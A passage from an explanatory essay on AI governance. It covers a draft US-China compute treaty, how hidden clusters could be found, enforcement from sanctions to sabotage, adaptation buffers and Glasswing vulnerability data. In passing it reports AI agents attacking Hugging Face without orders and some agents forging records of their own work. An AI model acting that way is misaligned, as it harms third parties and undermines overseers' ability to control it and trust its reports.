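|---|---|---|
| New model | Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Over 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Any training between 10²² and these limits | 10²² or more | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
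| Any smaller training run | Under 10²² | No approval needed |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit for a new model, and training gpt-oss-120b took about five times as many. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. People could keep running those models, partly because nobody could retrieve the published ones.

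Members would have 120 days to find every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have to move each cluster to a declared site or declare its existing site, and then update their register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving the chips would give 14 days' notice. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running older models, while inspectors watched.

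The draft would also require members to stop or closely monitor research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this restriction but see no alternative, because better methods steadily reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and a limit on chips alone would soon fail.

By one estimate, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Officials could interview those people and track where they work. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a small group working on an unfashionable idea with ordinary computers could easily escape notice. Each country would set its own penalties for illegal research. The draft agreement requires the penalties to be strong enough to deter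 it but doesn't specify fines or prison terms.

A member that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection. The accused country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and could face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking one would look suspicious, and each country would still have its spies and satellites, but this veto is a serious weakness in an agreement meant mainly for those two countries.

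Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. Their draft would also do little about personal models that people already have, because it limits training rather than publication. Removing a model's refusals usually takes far fewer operations than the 10²² at which monitoring begins, so it wouldn't need approval. But if the research ban held, better models would mostly stop appearing, and open models could catch up with today's closed ones but not improve much beyond them.

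### Finding a hidden cluster

Large data centres are easiest to detect by their electricity use. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts even before cooling. Satellites can detect the heat, as well as the power lines and substations. A government could hide a cluster inside another facility that uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every smelter. These methods work well down to about 10,000 chips. A cluster of 16 chips would be hard to detect this way because it uses only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

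Sales records can reveal smaller clusters, since even a secret government project probably bought its chips from a known manufacturer. But these records don't show smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that smugglers had probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Police could pose as buyers to catch private traders, but that would be much harder in a country whose government was buying the chips.

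Inspectors can easily recognise a data centre once inside, but they first need to know which building to visit. They also have to find out what the chips are doing. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so inspectors could limit training by restricting the connections between chips. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results.

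It is harder to tell whether a finished model is doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues could largely set this problem aside in 2025 because the models available that August didn't seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption now looks out of date, because METR's reviews of Anthropic this autumn found that AI was speeding up AI research. An agreement signed today would probably have to monitor what large numbers of AI agents were working on.

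People who know about a project may be the best source of information about violations. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and found that outsiders and defectors had exposed two of the worst violations. An Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors revealed that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons despite a treaty that banned them but had no inspections.

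The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families. A large AI project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. But a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their relatives, and a whistleblower might come forward only after training had finished. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants, but they may not want to share evidence that would expose a source.

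AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods would be enough to start with. Inspectors could work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware, which would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. This is convincing for a company that has agreed to let inspectors in, but it doesn't help with undeclared sites.

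The speed of registering clusters matters as much as the coverage. Scher and colleagues estimated how soon authorities could register clusters of different sizes, and how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
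| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

These estimates are based on low-precision arithmetic, which doubles a chip's speed, and fairly efficient use. At ordinary precision and 40% utilisation, sixteen chips would need about five years instead of two. Even at that slower rate, if officials took a month to find a cluster of 1,000 chips, its owner could already have finished training a banned model and copied the weights elsewhere.

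### How much certainty is enough?

No set of methods will find everything, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes a lesson from the talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so on-site inspections were needed too. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

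According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection, and both countries went on testing underground for decades.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose 200 buildings in a country look suspicious and one contains a secret cluster. If inspectors searched 20 at random, the most the draft allows in a year, they would have a 10% chance of finding it. If good intelligence cut the list to 40 buildings, the chance would rise to 50%.

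Whether that is enough depends on what a cheat stands to gain and lose. If *d* is the chance of detection, a government that simply weighs the expected results will be deterred when

*d × loss if caught > (1 − d) × gain if not caught*

If a government has a 10% chance of being caught cheating, deterring it requires that the loss from being caught be more than nine times the gain from cheating undetected. At 50%, the loss only has to be larger than the gain. A government that expected a secret project to give it permanent military superiority might accept almost any risk of being caught, so more inspections might not deter it.

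Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare their largest training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping either country's progress. Both might value the warning if neither expected a small lead to last. But if one side thought it could win a lasting monopoly, it would have no reason to warn its rival, which Daley sees as a limit on what verification can do.

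He also warns that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Detailed records of how chips are used would reassure a rival, but they might also reveal military work or trade secrets. Better AI analysis would extract more of both kinds of information from the same records, so the country under inspection would want to hand over less. Politicians who opposed the agreement could then cite the missing records and demand more intrusive checks.

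Wasil and colleagues note that the United States has already rejected a proposed way of verifying the biological weapons treaty because of concern about companies' secrets. Chips that made it possible to verify how they had been used without revealing the details might ease this conflict between verification and secrecy. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that designs secure enough to resist a competent government would take two to five years to develop.

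Panda and McKeon think politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, but they still want the technical work done before politicians ask for it. American and Soviet scientists set a good precedent in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Two years later, both countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit underground tests. A joint experiment at one American and one Chinese data centre would be a cheap way to learn which AI checks work.

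### From lost benefits to military strikes

Detecting a violation does little good unless someone acts on it. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later. The United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas, but the inspections did not resume.

The mildest penalty is to withdraw the benefits of membership. The IAEA helps its members with peaceful nuclear technology, and the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban gives similar help with chemistry. Under the AI draft, members could buy AI chips and keep using them, while non-members would normally get none. The coalition could also stop outsiders from renting its chips or using its AI services. This would give most countries a strong incentive to join and comply, though the incentive would be weaker for a country that makes its own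 chips.

Economic sanctions come next, along with frozen assets and visa bans. They work best when a government believes that complying will end them. Years of sanctions helped persuade Iran to accept a 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear work. The United States withdrew three years later under a new president and restored its sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped complying. The United States and China would each have to convince the other that a change of government wouldn't undo an AI agreement.

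The coalition could also order a violator to surrender some of its chips, or cut off its supply of replacements. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and give up or disable all its large clusters during that time. A determined government might refuse and keep its hardware, as North Korea kept its plutonium. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as switches that would let China and the United States permanently disable each other's clusters, though neither country's military is likely to welcome such switches.

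The next step is sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer program that was reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. A similar attack could damage a cluster or spoil a training run without killing anyone, but the victim could repair the damage and might retaliate.

The last step is to seize or bomb the chips. The draft allows this when there is credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence or is breaking certain other rules. Except in an emergency, members would have to try sanctions and diplomacy first. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it couldn't seize territory or overthrow the government. Other members would promise not to treat the attack as aggression.

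Oddly, the rules would require a country to get the consent of both the United States and China for a challenge inspection, but would let it start bombing without a vote and defend its decision to the council afterwards. A nuclear power also seems unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate if it is attacked. Even against weaker countries, bombing can make verification harder, as it did in Iran, where inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium.

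### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Most of these penalties would work better against a small country than against the two that lead in AI. For those two, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on threats of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If either country tried to dominate the world with AI, the other would disrupt the project, so neither would have a good reason to try.

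A rival would begin by spying. It might then blackmail an employee into tampering with the training data, or hack the cluster so that the finished model performed badly. If that wasn't enough, it could openly attack the cooling system or a nearby power station, and finally the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that missiles would be necessary. They want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance, and to build data centres away from cities.

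Nuclear deterrence works through retaliation after an attack, but a government sabotaging a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that governments may not be able to see enough of a rival's work to act in time. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not a better training method, so a government might miss a real breakthrough or attack a project that was nowhere near one.

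Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that a rival doesn't need perfect information. They argued that a bid for superintelligence would involve many people and chips, and that companies' security is too weak to keep out a major intelligence agency. That is probably true today, but it means that MAIM depends on the same weak security that makes theft of model weights possible. If developers learned to protect their weights against the best state attackers, their rivals would find their projects harder to observe and sabotage.

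Analysts at RAND warned that an attack on another country's data centres could start a war, and that a government that feared such an attack might strike first or move its project underground. Supporters of MAIM answer that the early steps are covert and cause limited damage. They also argue that governments would be tempted to attack a rival on the verge of superintelligence whether or not the policy had a name, so agreeing on the steps beforehand is safer.

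The second argument is stronger, but mistakes would still be likely. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and a nervous government might blame a foreign power. An American company's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face without orders. If similar agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether to believe that nobody had ordered the attack.

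MAIM might make two governments more careful about a few enormous projects, but it wouldn't stop either country's companies from publishing weaker models that could still be dangerous.

### What would it take to police individuals?

Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls threefold each year if research continues. At that rate, a task that would take a single H100 32 years today would take it just over a year if started three years from now. At Epoch AI's faster rate, the same reduction would take only two years. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". That is their main reason for restricting research instead.

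The problem is more immediate with running a model than with training one. To find every copy of a banned model, a government would need every computer to have software that recognised the model's weights, even after someone had altered them. Owners could remove the software or keep an old computer offline. The police would then have to search homes, and a memory stick is easy to hide.

Bostrom argues that if any individual could cause mass destruction, a government would need preventive policing good enough to stop practically anyone before they act. In his deliberately extreme example, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously transmit recordings. AI systems examine the recordings and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who can send the police.

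Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people. In a country of 100 million adults, 100 of whom are preparing an attack, a system that flags 99% of the attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. Roughly one in every thousand people flagged would be guilty. The police could investigate further before arresting anyone, but they would have to do so quickly, and a single attacker they missed might be enough to cause the disaster.

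Such a system would severely damage liberty, and not only for people who were wrongly accused. Journalists couldn't protect their sources, and opposition politicians couldn't meet in private. Bostrom acknowledges that it could make tyranny much easier, and that building it is risky even if its makers never intend to switch it on. He thinks it might still be better than the destruction of civilisation. He might be right if destruction were otherwise certain, but there is no evidence that today's personal models pose that kind of danger.

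The surveillance system would also be dangerous because it would need AI to watch everyone. Anyone who took control of that AI would have extraordinary power over the population, as would an unaligned AI running the system. Ordinary policing is much more limited. Officers can get a warrant to investigate someone who has threatened an attack or bought dangerous materials, without treating every computer owner as a suspect. They would miss some attackers, which is a reason to limit the capabilities of personal models before publishing them.

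### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in the summer of 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks lapsed after the change of government in Washington.

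The US and China planned talks for mid-September 2026, the first devoted entirely to AI since Trump returned to office (Chen, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. Xi called for safeguards, while Trump resisted new limits (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", which it said was the term both sides had agreed to use for AI. It also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which both governments confirmed, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to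 tell the other. If agents escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese one, officials would at least have an agreed way to contact each other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump didn't discuss how to define superintelligence. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the countries should cooperate on security risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no limits on models or chips.

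The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

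| Date | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Affirmed by both presidents |
| September 2026 | Regular AI dialogue | White House fact sheet |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Confirmed by both governments |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports, with no published terms |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in military AI decisions | Bessent's spoken account |

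None of these commitments limits training, chips or the publication of weights, so inspectors would have nothing to verify. Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to their agreement. A channel like the one announced in September belongs to the second stage, and enforceable limits begin only in the third. The second stage also includes private disclosures about data centres and advance notice of large training runs, which neither government has publicly promised.

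The two countries are also still competing over the chips that would have to be counted under any such agreement. The stricter American export rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip restrictions among the main tests of the improved relationship.

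## Could society adapt instead of preventing the spread?

No government has promised to stop its companies from publishing dangerous weights, so capable models will probably keep spreading. Toner thinks the main strategy against misuse should be to prepare for what those models will be able to do. She accepts that AI could help terrorists kill thousands or even millions of people, and that society can't yet reliably prevent such attacks. But she thinks that trying to keep dangerous abilities away from everyone indefinitely would damage freedom and would fail anyway, because any given capability gets cheaper to reach every year.

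### Adaptation buffers

Toner's term "adaptation buffer" means the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During that time, people know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences. How long they have depends on two dates:

*time to prepare = date of wide availability − date of a clear warning*

Developers can delay the first date by keeping a new model private for a while. Testers can bring the second forward, for example by measuring how much each new model helps novices plan a biological attack. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a clear warning, so in her view the time to prepare for that danger began almost two years ago.

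Toner suggests teaching the operators of power grids and other essential services about the attacks they will soon face, and helping them change their security. Developers could build the best models' skills into widely used security software before attackers have the same skills. Governments could plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Toner isn't an expert on hacking or biology and offers these only as illustrations, but they show that much of the preparation doesn't require AI.

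She also admits the strategy could fail. If AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. That would leave no buffer, because people would already have the weights.

Toner is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against loss of control. Societies have often adapted to new tools that criminals could use, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people.

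### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to plan these defences. It separates measures that change what AI can do or who has it from measures that reduce the harm once people have it. It calls the second kind adaptation and treats it as a complement to the first. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

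Adaptation can work at three points. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedies limit the damage afterwards. In rough terms:

*expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success*

Halving all three would cut the expected harm to an eighth. If a newly published model led to eight times as many attempts, those improvements would only offset the increase.

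Bernardi and colleagues apply the scheme to attacks on essential infrastructure. The biological measures in the table come from Toner's list, sorted by the same scheme.

| Point of action | Attack on a power grid | Pathogen made with a model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Detect intruders early; prosecute attackers across borders | Screen orders for synthetic DNA; control access to key materials |
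| Defend | Find and fix software flaws; share warnings | Develop vaccines that work against many strains |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; practised plans for restarting the grid | Disease monitoring; stocks of protective equipment; rapid vaccine production |

Most of these measures work no matter which model the attacker used. A company that makes DNA can refuse a suspicious order without knowing whether the customer got help from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

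Early detection is especially valuable in an outbreak. If infections double every five days, detecting the disease 30 days sooner could mean dealing with one sixty-fourth as many cases. But some remedies are slow. In 2020 almost 11 months passed between the publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. That is longer than open models usually take to catch up with closed ones, so vaccine laboratories and factories would need to be ready in advance.

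Bernardi and colleagues also apply the scheme to loss of control. Laws could require human approval for high-stakes decisions, and officials could remove a harmful AI system from its role. These measures suit a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand over decisions to AI bit by bit. They would do little against agents that forge the records of their own work, as some of OpenAI's did in July.

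### How large companies used Project Glasswing

The best test of an adaptation buffer so far is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview. It began on 7 April 2026 with a small group of organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the buffer lasted a little under five months.

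Large companies found many flaws in that time. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records to compare companies that had Mythos with Chinese and Russian technology companies that couldn't get it. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and disclosed about two and a half times as many serious ones. They fixed flaws as quickly as before despite the extra work.

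Mosk found no sign that publishing so many flaws helped attackers. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. But the number they exploited didn't change, so the share fell largely because companies disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. This is good evidence that the disclosures did no harm, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer.

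Anthropic chose the companies, and they were already among the largest and best-resourced in the world. Mosk's records also show when a company released a fix but not whether its customers installed it.

### How slowly open-source flaws got fixed

Anthropic also used Mythos and other models to search open-source software, which much of the internet depends on and volunteers often maintain. Repairs there have been much slower. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) contains the company's first public count of repairs. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) contains another from early September, just after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic (2026) published the latest figures in November.

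| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Flaws patched |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 629 |

Maintainers fixed roughly 100 flaws a month both before and after GLM-5.3 appeared, while the number of possible flaws the models found rose from under 1,000 a month to more than 5,000. By November, about 4,460 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers remained unpatched. At 100 a month, fixing them all would take almost four years, although some will turn out to be false alarms.

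VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixed flaws, up 15 from early September, based on Anthropic's ledger (the company's public list of individual findings). Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since fixed, even if they never replied to the report, while VulnCheck counted only flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. Neither figure includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft made to their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws and ended its article with an advertisement.

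The broader count is the better measure of repairs, but it still supports VulnCheck's main complaint that Anthropic finds flaws far faster than anyone fixes them. VulnCheck misread the rise in findings marked as duplicates, from two to about 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed its reports. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate in the ledger is a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings.

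Many of the reports are also less urgent than they look. According to Garrity, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same findings that high. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Checking false alarms takes time that volunteers could have spent fixing real flaws.

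Each step is limited by the number of people available to do it. By October Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In the spring, some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. At the launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, Mosk reports. The credits could also pay for some repairs, but they don't pay volunteers to check those repairs.

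Companies that own their code can move much faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic security tool used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. So the large companies seem to have used the buffer fairly well, but the volunteers couldn't. A longer delay alone would have done little for open-source software, since an extra month at the same pace would have produced only about 100 more fixes. Paying more people to check reports and write fixes would probably have helped more.

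A software fix protects people only once they install it, which is partly why GLM-5.3 could still break into Firefox months after Mozilla's work with Mythos.

### The case against restricting access

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", oppose a permanent system of denial in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They think such measures are sometimes justified but need much better evidence than ordinary rules do.

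They expect non-proliferation to grow more intrusive, because open models follow closed ones within months. To pursue it seriously, a government would have to license releases, restrict open weights and perhaps limit access to hosted models too. It would also be relying on a single barrier, which one discovery that made training much cheaper could break. A society that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more.

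The essay's main historical example is encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always be able to read private messages, and investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Officials and courts later removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is a useful warning that officials may not foresee how a technology will be used. But encryption mainly protects its user, whereas a model that builds exploits can directly harm other people.

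Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with automatic testing tools is closer. For years, programs called fuzzers have found flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, but they became mainly defensive tools because software companies could run them on their own code. Unlike a fuzzer, GLM-5.3 can also turn a flaw into a working attack.

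In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) worries more about who would be left without AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. Most other countries can't train a frontier model, so open weights are one of their few ways to run a capable model under their own control. Without them, a Brazilian ministry that wanted to use AI on confidential records would have to send the records to a foreign company, which could raise its prices or cut off the ministry's access.

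Gomes also thinks restrictions push people towards places with less oversight. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and in a 2025 survey 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase the number of people with dangerous models. Gomes would instead build checks into the chips that run the models, but that wouldn't cover the chips people already own.

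Restrictions could also weaken safety research. Hossain and colleagues could test the safeguards of 21 models because the developers had published the weights. Outsiders need the company's permission to test closed models this way, and METR had to leave most of its best evidence about Anthropic out of its public assessment. Bernardi and colleagues list outside scrutiny and less concentration of power in a few companies among the benefits of open weights. A law could preserve some of these benefits by leaving weaker models open and giving researchers supervised access to the strongest, although the researchers would then depend on whoever granted it.

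### What adaptation can't fix

Attackers can often adopt a new model faster than defenders can because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, a criminal doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. A gang can download a model tonight, while a hospital may need a budget, a supplier and weeks of testing to replace an old system. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the early internet had a painful period when teenagers could bring down major websites. Society recovered, but it might not recover from a similar period with engineered pathogens.

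Repair is also uneven between countries. Anthropic's rules bar Chinese and Russian companies, so the head start made their software less secure relative to American companies' software. Mosk found that independent researchers who are paid to find flaws partly corrected this. They had been competing with Mythos, and many moved to software it hadn't been used on. Those who had worked only on the code of companies with access reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

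GLM-5.3 then gave the excluded companies a tool comparable to Mythos Preview, but criminals got it on the same day. Governments could reduce the problem by including hospitals, small companies and foreign software makers earlier. Anthropic might reasonably refuse to let companies in China use Mythos, but it could still report the flaws it found in their products.

Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the developer of an open model can't extend the buffer if defenders need longer than expected. Z.ai spent two weeks testing with selected partners, about as long as maintainers take, on average, to fix one serious flaw that Mythos has found. Defences also have to keep working for as long as copies of the model exist, even as people find better ways to use it.

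### Where the two camps agree

When Toner questions people who call for non-proliferation, many say they want something much more modest. They would delay open releases of new capabilities by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models, and give defenders time to prepare. Many of them expect AI to advance so quickly that the restrictions would matter only briefly, and they worry about loss of control at least as much as terrorism. Toner thinks they would be more convincing if they said so, because talk of keeping AI from terrorists forever sounds like a plan for permanent surveillance.

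Their opponents also accept some delay. Kapoor and Narayanan say restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run, and they consider chip export controls a modest measure. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing frontier models in stages. So both camps could support early access for defenders, DNA screening and better security for hospitals, none of which would require searching home computers.

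Agreement in principle has led to little action. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this partly on the US government, which finds it easier to give orders to a few AI companies than to pass laws, find money and coordinate thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies. This is also a problem for their own strategy, because a government that can't organise those defences will waste any time a delay provides.

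If the defences weren't ready when a delay ended, the camps would still disagree about whether to extend it. A long delay for models that can hack would leave many small companies and open-source developers without the best defensive tools, as Z.ai argues. The case for extending the delay would be much stronger for a model that could reliably help a novice make a pathogen, but only if every developer able to publish such a model agreed to wait.
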